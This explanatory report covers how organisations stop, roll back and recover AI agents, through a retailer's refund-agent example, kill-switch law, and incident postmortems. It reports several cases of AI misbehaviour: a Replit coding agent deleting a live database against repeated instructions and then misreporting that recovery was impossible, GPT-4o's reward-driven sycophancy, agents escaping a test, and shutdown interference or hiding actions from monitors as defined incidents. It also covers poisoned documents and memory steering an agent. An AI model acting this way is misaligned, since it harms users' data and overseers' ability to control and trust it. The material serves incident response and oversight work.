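Few organisations seem to hold such rehearsals. ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security, privacy and related fields how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. More than half (56%) did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% thought it would take longer. According to ISACA's discussion of the poll, only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

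These are the respondents' own estimates, and ISACA did not time any shutdowns. An auditor who answers "don't know" may work with an engineer who could stop the system in a minute. The optimistic answers are also doubtful. Of the 32% who expected to finish within an hour, at least 20 percentage points came from people who reported no tested process.

ISACA's European results, from 681 respondents in February, were similar. Of these respondents, 59% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system, and 21% said they could do it within half an hour.

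The poll also found confusion about who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, which could slow down the decision to stop it. Of those asked, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of information security, while 20% did not know. A retailer can avoid an argument during an incident by naming beforehand the people who may stop the agent and telling them they will not be blamed for a false alarm.

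### Duties to provide a stop in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties along with the logging duties.

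The words "safe state" matter because an abrupt stop can be dangerous. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. For software that handles payments, a safe state would mean that every payment has either been completed and recorded or not started. The Act sets no time limit for reaching that state and no schedule for testing the button.

EU rules for algorithmic trading are more precise. Since 2018, investment firms that trade by algorithm have needed "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. At all times, its compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does.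 Trading venues need a similar function to use if a firm cannot cancel its own orders.

In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's staff had no written procedures for such an incident.

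The trading rules are a good model for the refund agent. They specify what the firm must be able to cancel, require records that make a narrow stop possible, and give a second organisation its own kill switch. The retailer could ask its payment company for the same. But a trading algorithm is easier to stop than an AI agent, because it acts only through orders at known venues. An agent with internet access can act in places that nobody listed. Even in trading, the kill function cancels only unexecuted orders and does not reverse completed trades.

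Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall the model itself, and to fine a provider that does not comply. This power covers what companies may sell, and the law does not require a technical means of shutting a model down within minutes.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

American federal law does not require AI developers to be able to stop their models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9917, would require this of the largest companies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write the detailed rules. The terms below come from the text that Lieu's office posted.

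The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would update both definitions every year. The bill would not cover the retailer but might cover its supplier.

A covered company would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a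 goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The department would have to consider graduated measures when it writes the rules. A company might first slow the system down, limit its users or reduce its computing power. It could then disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. The measures also include moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

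If a covered incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which government inspectors would verify. Preserving the weights would let investigators rerun the model, which METR could not do after the Hugging Face incident.

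The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. One day of the larger penalty is about two weeks' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so paying the penalty for a few days might cost it less than complying.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and failure to reply would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the department's reply was due. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

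As of 30 November, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, although Lieu will then be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

### The argument over a legal kill switch

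The bill's sponsors argue that companies are releasing systems that act on their own without any legal duty to be able to stop them, and that the government lacks a clear power to intervene. They point out that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, compares the switch to the brakes that let a car go fast. He argues that customers will trust an agent with more important work if its developer can stop it.

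There is also an economic argument for a legal duty. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when one is trivial to build, because they would lose business and help their competitors. A company in that position might wait too long, and the people harmed by the delay may not be its customers.

The bill might not have covered the two cases that its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast notes that a covered incident must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. The department could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, but that argument might fail. The bill might not have covered the Anthropic case either, because the emergency power applies only after an incident, and a model's ability to hack is not an incident in itself.

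Other parts of the definition may be too broad. A loss-of-control scenario requires no minimum harm, so a trivial failure to follow instructions might qualify. Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

H.R. 9917 gives the emergency power to a member of the president's cabinet. A rival Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave control of the switch with the companies, according to Stan, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Choosing who decides is difficult because the company knows most about its system but also has the most to lose from stopping it. A government department has less to lose, but it may act late or for political reasons. H.R. 9917's requirements for consultation,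 a report to Congress and court review offer some protection, though mostly after the order has taken effect.

Stopping a widely used model could also cause serious harm. If the government shut down the supplier's model, the refund agent would stop along with thousands of unrelated systems, some of which might matter far more than refunds. The supplier would have to notify the retailer, but not necessarily in advance. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for such a shutdown. The retailer's plan would be the same fallback it needs for an ordinary outage.

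A switch that can stop a supplier's whole service is also a target for attack. Someone who stole the right credentials or convincingly forged a government order could cause the disruption that the switch is supposed to prevent. Authentication and splitting the switch by region or customer both reduce this risk, but splitting it makes a complete halt slower.

These objections apply mainly to the government's power to order a shutdown. They are much weaker against a duty on companies to build a switch, test it and publish how long a shutdown takes. Some other initiatives focus on that part. California's governor signed an order on 18 September telling officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and check regularly that it works. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bill in Congress, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. The UK government rejected calls for a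 kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

None of these measures solves the problem of open weights. H.R. 9917 covers companies that offer a model through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a publisher that only offers downloads. When the department updates the definitions, it would have to consider how companies release their weights. It could try to include such publishers, but they would still have no way to stop the copies. An order could take a hosted model away from every law-abiding customer while an attacker kept using a downloaded model of similar ability.

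## Rolling back to an earlier version

A retailer that has stopped its refund agent will usually want an earlier version running soon. Rolling back an ordinary program can be as simple as restoring last week's file. But the refund agent has at least seven parts that affect its behaviour, and an old version of one may not work with the current versions of the others.

### What belongs to one version

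Suppose release 31 of the agent worked well. Release 32 used a newer model, and the engineers made two other changes to suit it. They deleted the system prompt's instruction to ask for a photograph of any damage, because the newer model always did so anyway. They also changed the payment tool to take amounts in pence instead of pounds.

Customers then complain that the new model is curt, and the retailer restores only the old model. The new prompt has no instruction to ask for photographs, so the old model now gives refunds without evidence of damage. If the retailer also restores the old prompt, the model asks for photographs again. But the old prompt has a worked example that writes a £40 refund as "amount: 40", and the new tool reads amounts in pence, so the customer gets 40p. To get release 31 working again, the retailer has to restore the old model, prompt and tool together.

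| Part | What can go wrong if only this part goes back |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights | The prompt relies on habits that only the newer model has |
| System prompt | It describes tools or policies that have since changed |
| Safety filters | Their thresholds suit a different model's wording |
| Retrieval index | Searches find the wrong policies |
| Tool definitions | The model sends amounts or dates in a format that the tool misreads |
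| Sampling settings | A temperature chosen for one model makes another erratic |
| Serving software | Old code cannot read conversations saved by the new code |

The retrieval index stores a list of numbers that a small "embedding" model computes for each document. The search finds documents whose numbers are close to those of the customer's question. Numbers from different embedding models are not comparable, so if the documents and the question were processed with different models, the search still returns documents but chooses them poorly, which is easy to overlook.

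The usual solution is a release manifest, a file that lists the exact version of every part of the system. Engineers never edit an existing manifest. They issue a new one for each change, and roll back by pointing the software at an earlier one. The policy documents must be handled separately, because restoring last month's index with its contents would also restore last month's returns policy.

### Releasing in stages

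A rollback is least disruptive while few customers are using the new version. The retailer could send 5% of its requests, or 1,000 a week, to release 32 and the rest to release 31. Engineers call the small group a canary. The software should assign each customer to one version, so that nobody changes version in the middle of a complaint.

During the trial, the retailer compares the two releases over the same days, using measures such as wrong payments and how many customers ask for a person. It decides beforehand how bad a result will trigger a rollback, because people who have spent a month on a release tend to find reasons to wait. Release 31 is still running, so switching back means changing one routing setting. Staff then check that every server has switched, send test requests with known answers, and watch the measure that triggered the rollback until it returns to normal.

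Choosing the trigger is harder than it looks. Suppose release 31 pays wrongly once in 1,000 requests and release 32 does so three times. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of wrong payments in the canary, the chance of seeing at least $k$ is roughly

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

In one week, $\lambda$ is 1 if nothing has changed and 3 if the rate has tripled. A trigger of four wrong payments would go off by chance in 2% of weeks, but it would catch a tripled rate only 35% of the time. After four weeks, when $\lambda$ is 4 or 12, a trigger of nine has the same false-alarm rate and catches a tripled rate about 85% of the time. Sending 20% of traffic to the new release would give the same result in one week. Either way, if the rate has tripled, the retailer should expect about 12 wrong payments by the time it can be fairly sure.

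This also assumes that software can recognise a wrong payment. For a fault in tone or judgement, there may be nothing to count.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the GPT-4o update that made the model overly flattering passed a staged release. The standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to confirm this. It relied on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

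The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The test also used these ratings as one of its measures, and a model trained to earn good ratings will probably score well on them.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

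Changing the prompt first was sensible, because a company can replace a few lines of text much faster than it can move a large service to different weights. But this creates a combination of prompt and model that nobody has tested for long. Engineers also have to undo the prompt change when they restore the old model, or that model will run with instructions meant to correct a fault it never had.

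OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results look good.

### Faults with unchanged weights

Restoring older weights would not have helped with six faults that Anthropic described in two published postmortems. The first three were in the software that serves its models, and the other three were in its coding agent Claude Code and related products.

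| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Misconfigured servers corrupt the output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| New code sometimes picks the wrong token | 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 and 17 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
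| A bug discards earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A new prompt line limits the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

#### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains why three faults took so long to find. One of them, a routing fault, initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected repeatedly because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Reversing the 29 August change would presumably have reduced the number of misrouted requests but left the original fault in place.

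The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software drop the most probable next token. Anthropic had added a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024 and removed it in August because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The retailer made the same kind of mistake when it deleted the line about photographs.

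Users had been complaining since early August, but the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Those rules are worth having, but a company with such rules needs other ways to reproduce a fault.

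#### The Claude Code faults of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described similar confusion. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline.

Only one of them was an ordinary bug. The code was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for over an hour, but it kept clearing it on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

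The line in the system prompt limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After users complained, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3% drop on one of them. By contrast, the company's tests of the reduced reasoning had correctly predicted slightly worse answers and much shorter waits. Anthropic had misjudged whether users would prefer better answers or shorter waits, which no regression test would have revealed.

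Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic also releases it gradually, with a "soak period" for problems to appear before more people receive it.

### When the older version is the faulty one

Knight Capital, a broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 in a software failure that its staff made worse by rolling back. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events. Starting on 27 July, Knight copied new code in stages to the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The new code reused a flag (a yes/no marker on each order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. A technician did not copy the new code to the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.

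On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. Knight had moved part of Power Peg's code in 2005 without retesting the function. After that change, Power Peg could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

Knight's staff reasonably suspected the newest change and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. Knight had restored the old program without restoring the old meaning of the flag, much as the retailer restored a prompt that used pounds when the tool used pence. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have been safer. Comparing the code on all eight servers might also have exposed the fault. The system had sent staff 97 automatic emails naming Power Peg before the market opened,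 but the SEC found that staff did not generally review such messages.

Power Peg presumably worked when Knight last used it. A version is known to be good only for the software, data and settings it was tested with, so the retailer should retest an old release before relying on it.

Restoring an old release can also bring back a weakness the retailer has already repaired. If release 29 predates the red-team exercise, its payment tool still lets the model supply the delivery date, and restoring it lets attackers fake the date again. Someone who knows this has a reason to provoke a rollback, perhaps by flooding the canary with requests that set off the trigger. The retailer should therefore keep a list of releases that nobody may restore, and keep hard limits such as the payment cap outside the release so they apply whichever version is running. If no safe older version exists, engineers have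 to repair the current one, as Anthropic did with the routing fault and the reasoning bug.

### What a customer can restore

The retailer can restore its own prompt, policies and tools, but the model belongs to its supplier. Suppliers retire old versions, sometimes before a customer is ready to move. They may also change a model without changing its name. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name, and users could not simply switch back to an earlier version.

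Companies that call a model from their own software can often avoid this by pinning, or requesting a dated version that the supplier promises not to retrain. Pinning fixes the model's weights but not the servers that run it, so a pinned customer could still have received the corrupted output of August 2025. Access to the same model through Amazon or Google, which also sell Claude on their own platforms, would have been more useful. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither.

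Building an agent with a supplier's kit of ready-made code saves work, but it also gives the supplier more parts to change. The 2026 faults affected one such kit, the Claude Agent SDK, but not companies that called the model directly. The retailer can reduce the risk by pinning the kit's version too and running a fixed set of refund cases every day, which may reveal an unannounced change. It can also keep a tested release that uses another supplier's model, with a prompt written for that model.

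### Undoing what the agent did

Even a perfect rollback would not reverse the forty wrong refunds. Restoring the software only changes what the agent will do next, so undoing its actions requires repairing the files, databases and accounts it has already changed.

#### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database of live business records while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, including eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent was able to delete the records because the development and live versions of the app shared a database.

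The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY, although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. A model's statement that data is lost may be wrong, like any of its other output, so staff need a restore procedure that they have tried before an emergency.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun separating development databases from live ones, according to NDTV. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app. This separation protects live data better than any undo function, because the agent has no access to the database it might otherwise delete.

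Neon, which supplies databases to Replit, says it records every change to the data and typically keeps up to seven days of history. When a user selects an earlier point, Neon opens a view of the database as it was then, without copying the whole database, and Replit loads the code from the same point so that data and code match.

#### Snapshots and compensating actions

A snapshot is a saved copy of data from before the agent acted. Restoring it works well until somebody else changes the same data. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with small text files. Restoring the whole file removed the agent's edit along with any later edit by a person. Merging the two versions kept the person's edit if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If they overlapped, the software left the decision to a person. Similarly, if the retailer restored Sunday's order database on Tuesday,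 it would lose Monday's orders.

The retailer cannot take a snapshot of another company's systems, but it can sometimes run a compensating transaction, a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. In a method that database researchers described in 1987 as a "saga", each step in a task has a matching reversal, and if the task fails, the software runs the reversals in the opposite order. *POLAR* (2026) lists recent systems that apply this method to agents.

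*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Its software takes snapshots of the agent's own files and running programs. Before the agent changes a remote database, the software saves the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows are new. A rollback writes back the old values and deletes the new rows. The software added only 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system and database tasks. A greater obstacle is that the prototype can reverse only database commands and assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

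Many actions can't be fully undone. The retailer can ask a customer to return £40 but usually can't take it back, and a second email does not unsend the first. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use on a five-level scale of how hard their effects are to reverse. Of the 203 tools above the lowest level, 115 were at the highest, which includes deliberate disclosure to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals.

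#### Delaying the action

For irreversible actions, the better method is delayed commitment, in which the software holds an action until the rest of the task has passed its checks. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts outgoing messages and similar actions in an outbox and makes file changes on a separate copy. At the end, it examines the task as a whole, which can reveal, for instance, that a harmless-looking message summarises a log containing a secret key. In tests, Cordon stopped all 45 workflows that would have broken a policy, while controls modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

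*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods directly, testing each on 500 cases in which the agent prepared an email but the task then failed or someone cancelled it, so the email should not have been sent.

| Method | Emails sent wrongly, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
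| Delayed commitment | 0 |
| Delayed commitment, with email put in the wrong category | 300 |

The last row shows how much the results depend on someone labelling each tool correctly. Every properly configured method delivered all 500 legitimate emails, so the delay did not block any of them.

The advantage was smaller for ordinary recovery. On simulated retail tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, Mohammadi and colleagues' system finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restoring checkpoints and at most 7% for the other methods. If a task includes two irreversible actions, the first can be carried out before the second fails, and no software on the agent's side can prevent that.

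For the refund agent, a delay of a few hours might be enough. Suppose the forty wrong payments were spread evenly over eight hours and the retailer noticed after six. Without a delay, thirty payments would already have gone out. With a four-hour hold, only ten would have, and the retailer could cancel the other twenty. The agent would have to tell customers that their refund had been approved, not paid, since the money would not yet have moved.

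#### When the restored agent acts again

Restoring the agent's own state can cause a new error, because the agent loses its record of what it has already done. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent make a payment through a simulated bank, then restored it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The bank would have rejected a repeated reference number, but the model had generated a new one. A dishonest payee whose service the agent uses could crash the agent on purpose so that it is restored and pays again.

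Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore generate the unique number that protects the retailer against double refunds. The code can compute it from the order and the item. Single-use approvals also need protection against reuse. After a restore, the agent again had an approval that it had already used. A server that checked only the signature accepted it in both attempts, but a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

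Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that software would check after every restore, but they had not built it. Other agent software can also repeat actions after a restore. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of five agent frameworks that found five ways checkpoints and rollbacks can fail, including one that led to a double payment. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents' memory and state offered any rollback mechanism. Until better tools exist, the retailer should get a list of completed refunds from its payment company and compare it with the agent's restored records before letting the agent pay anyone.

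## Recovering from a compromise

Restoring an earlier version helps only if the attacker has not tampered with it. After a break-in, the intruder may still hold a working key, last night's backup may contain the forged policy, and the fault may be in the model. Recovery means containing the compromise, removing its effects and restoring a service that the retailer has good reason to trust.

### The order of the work

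*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance for incidents of all kinds. It replaced a 2012 edition that went through an incident phase by phase. The new edition follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and concentrates on outcomes, so an organisation has to get detailed procedures elsewhere.

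The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has tried to supply them in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework maps its advice to NIST's functions and adds sample playbooks, step-by-step plans for particular attacks. Applied to the forged returns policy, the sequence might look like this.

| Step | What the retailer does | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contain | Switches off the payment tool and suspends the contractor's account | Wiping the agent's memory at once |
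| Preserve evidence | Copies the traces, the policy store with its old revisions, the memory and the list of running versions | Copying only the server's logs |
| Find the extent | Looks for every task that read revision 7 and everything else the account uploaded | Stopping at the forty payments |
| Remove the cause | Closes the intruder's way in, then deletes the forgery | Doing these in the opposite order |
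| Restore | Rebuilds the search index from checked documents and restarts with a low payment limit | Using a backup from after Sunday night |
| Verify | Repeats the forty requests many times and attacks by the same route | Repeating each request once |
| Report | Tells customers, the supplier and any regulator | Waiting for the investigation to end |

The first two steps can conflict. The Coalition's framework recommends making forensic copies before containment, but copying a large store could take an hour, and the agent might keep making payments in the meantime. Responders can switch off the payment tool first, because cutting off access destroys no data. Resetting memory and purging conversation histories, which the framework also lists as containment, should wait for the copies because they change data. OpenAI's rebuild, which wiped its agents' message board from the live server, shows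 the risk of losing data.

Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) argues that ordinary playbooks were not written with AI agents in mind. Responders following a typical playbook look for malicious files, wipe the infected machine and reinstall from a clean image. But the forged policy is a harmless-looking text file that no virus scanner would flag, and it would survive a reinstallation because it sits in the company's own data. If the attack is in the model's weights, the "clean" image may contain it. Responders also like to reproduce a fault before they fix it, but a model may answer the same request differently, so the framework tells organisations to keep the raw outputs.

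An injected instruction that fooled the refund agent remains in the trace, and it may also fool an AI tool that investigators use to search the evidence. The framework suggests running such tools in an isolated environment. They also should not have any credentials, since they only need to read the evidence.

The framework is mostly checklists, and the Coalition gives no measurements of how well they work. Its playbook for poisoned memory starts with a "memory drift detector" flagging suspicious entries, which assumes that detection, the hardest part, already works. The framework is still a useful list of what to copy and whom to call.

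### Stolen credentials

Suppose someone steals the agent's payment key. The payment company's statement lists every payment made with it, including those missing from the agent's log, so the retailer can work out the direct loss fairly precisely. The retailer can also revoke the key and issue a new one with narrower permissions. If the thief took the key from an engineer's infected laptop, the engineer must replace the laptop before the new key is issued, or the thief will get that key too.

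It is harder to establish whether the thief used the stolen access to create more access, such as a second key, a new account or a scheduled job. Revoking the first key leaves these in place. It is also harder to establish whether the thief read or copied data, because many systems log reads less thoroughly than changes. Revoking access does not delete any copies the thief has already made.

#### The Salesloft Drift tokens

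The 2025 thefts through Drift show how much access one set of stolen credentials can give. Drift is the AI chat agent of the marketing platform Salesloft, according to iTnews' *Salesloft hacked via GitHub and AWS in March, Mandiant finds*. It connected to its customers' other systems with OAuth tokens, which let one program use another on a customer's behalf without the password.

The attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that they used the tokens to steal data from hundreds of organisations over ten days in mid-August.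 A Google analyst told The Record that there were at least 700 victims.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Salesloft and Salesforce, whose customer databases were the main target, revoked tokens for Drift's integrations on 20 August. This revocation was too narrow. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the integration, and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline and changed the stolen credentials.

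Mass revocation breaks working connections for customers who weren't attacked, but it doesn't require responders to know which tokens were stolen. In this case they did not know for at least eight days after the first revocation, so revoking every token on 20 August would have been better. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a company that depends on hundreds of integrations will hesitate. An inventory of every token, with its owner and the systems it opens, would speed up the decision.

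Revocation also could not recover the stolen records. The attackers searched them for more passwords and keys, so each victim had to replace any secret its staff had ever pasted into a customer record. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the attackers created at least one new user account in early September, after the revocations, and interprets this as an attempt to keep access. The guest user in Salesloft's statement dates from months earlier, so these may be two different accounts, or one of the dates may be wrong.

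Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant, which checked that Drift's systems were separate from Salesloft's other products and supported the conclusion that the incident was contained. Salesloft then restored its own connection to Salesforce. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that the company did not disclose how the attackers first got into its GitHub account. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Salesloft closed that route.

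Drift was a valuable target because an agent that works across many systems needs credentials for all of them. The attack didn't depend on any weakness in Drift's model.

#### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

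In its preliminary report, Binance traces the attack to June, when an engineer on its wallet team installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. But according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attackers had by then learned what the engineer worked on and with whom, which even a proper cleanup of the machine could not undo.

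In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and sent a second engineer a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems of two wallet developers. There they found a token that let its holder deploy new programs, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Nine days later they deployed a malicious script able to reach the service that signs Binance's transactions, and the first thefts took four minutes.

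Binance suspended withdrawals, but the losses continued for almost four hours. The attackers had used their access to the signing service to create delegated permissions, which let them move assets outside the normal withdrawal system. Binance had to devise a way to revoke these permissions during the theft. The last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56 UTC, and Binance finished revoking the permission on one of the wallets 14 minutes later. Radar Digital reports that Binance has since rebuilt the affected wallet systems and the AI tool, replaced devices and revoked credentials. Rebuilding the tool was sensible because an intruder could have changed its settings or left instructions in its memory.

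People disagree about how much the tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim had AI the attackers could use. He called the other steps classic methods (a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission) and said, "None of it required a model". The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to AI-assisted programming. That claim has some support, because the engineer in June was trying to set up an AI coding assistant, but the tampered program was an ordinary installer that engineers use for many other purposes.

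Segal's account fits the published facts better. Constantin and Radar Digital both report that the attackers used the internal tool to get from one engineer's computer to two others, but neither explains what the tool did. The attackers would probably have succeeded without it if it only saved them time, but it may have been essential if it held permissions that the engineer lacked. In either case, a deployment token with narrower permissions might have stopped the theft at the next step. Binance has hired outside experts to review its findings, and they may settle the question.

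### A poisoned document or memory

The retailer knows that revision 7 of the returns policy caused forty wrong payments. If the agent only reads documents, deleting revision 7 and rebuilding the search index removes the cause. But many agents also keep notes between conversations. On Monday, the refund agent may have written in its memory that "kitchen goods have a 90-day return period". If so, that note will still influence decisions after the forged revision is deleted.

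The retailer can use its traces to find such notes. It first marks every task that read revision 7 and every note those tasks wrote. It then marks every later task that read a marked note, along with any notes that task wrote, and repeats this step until it finds nothing new. Suppose tasks that read the forgery wrote twelve notes, and tasks that read those notes wrote three more. Deleting the document alone would have left all fifteen. The method works only if each note carries the trace ID of the task that wrote it.

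It also marks many harmless notes, because the agent may read the forged policy during a task without using it. The retailer can delete these anyway if losing them only means the agent asks a customer the same question twice. Restoring the whole memory from before Sunday night instead would be quicker, but would discard every customer's notes since then.

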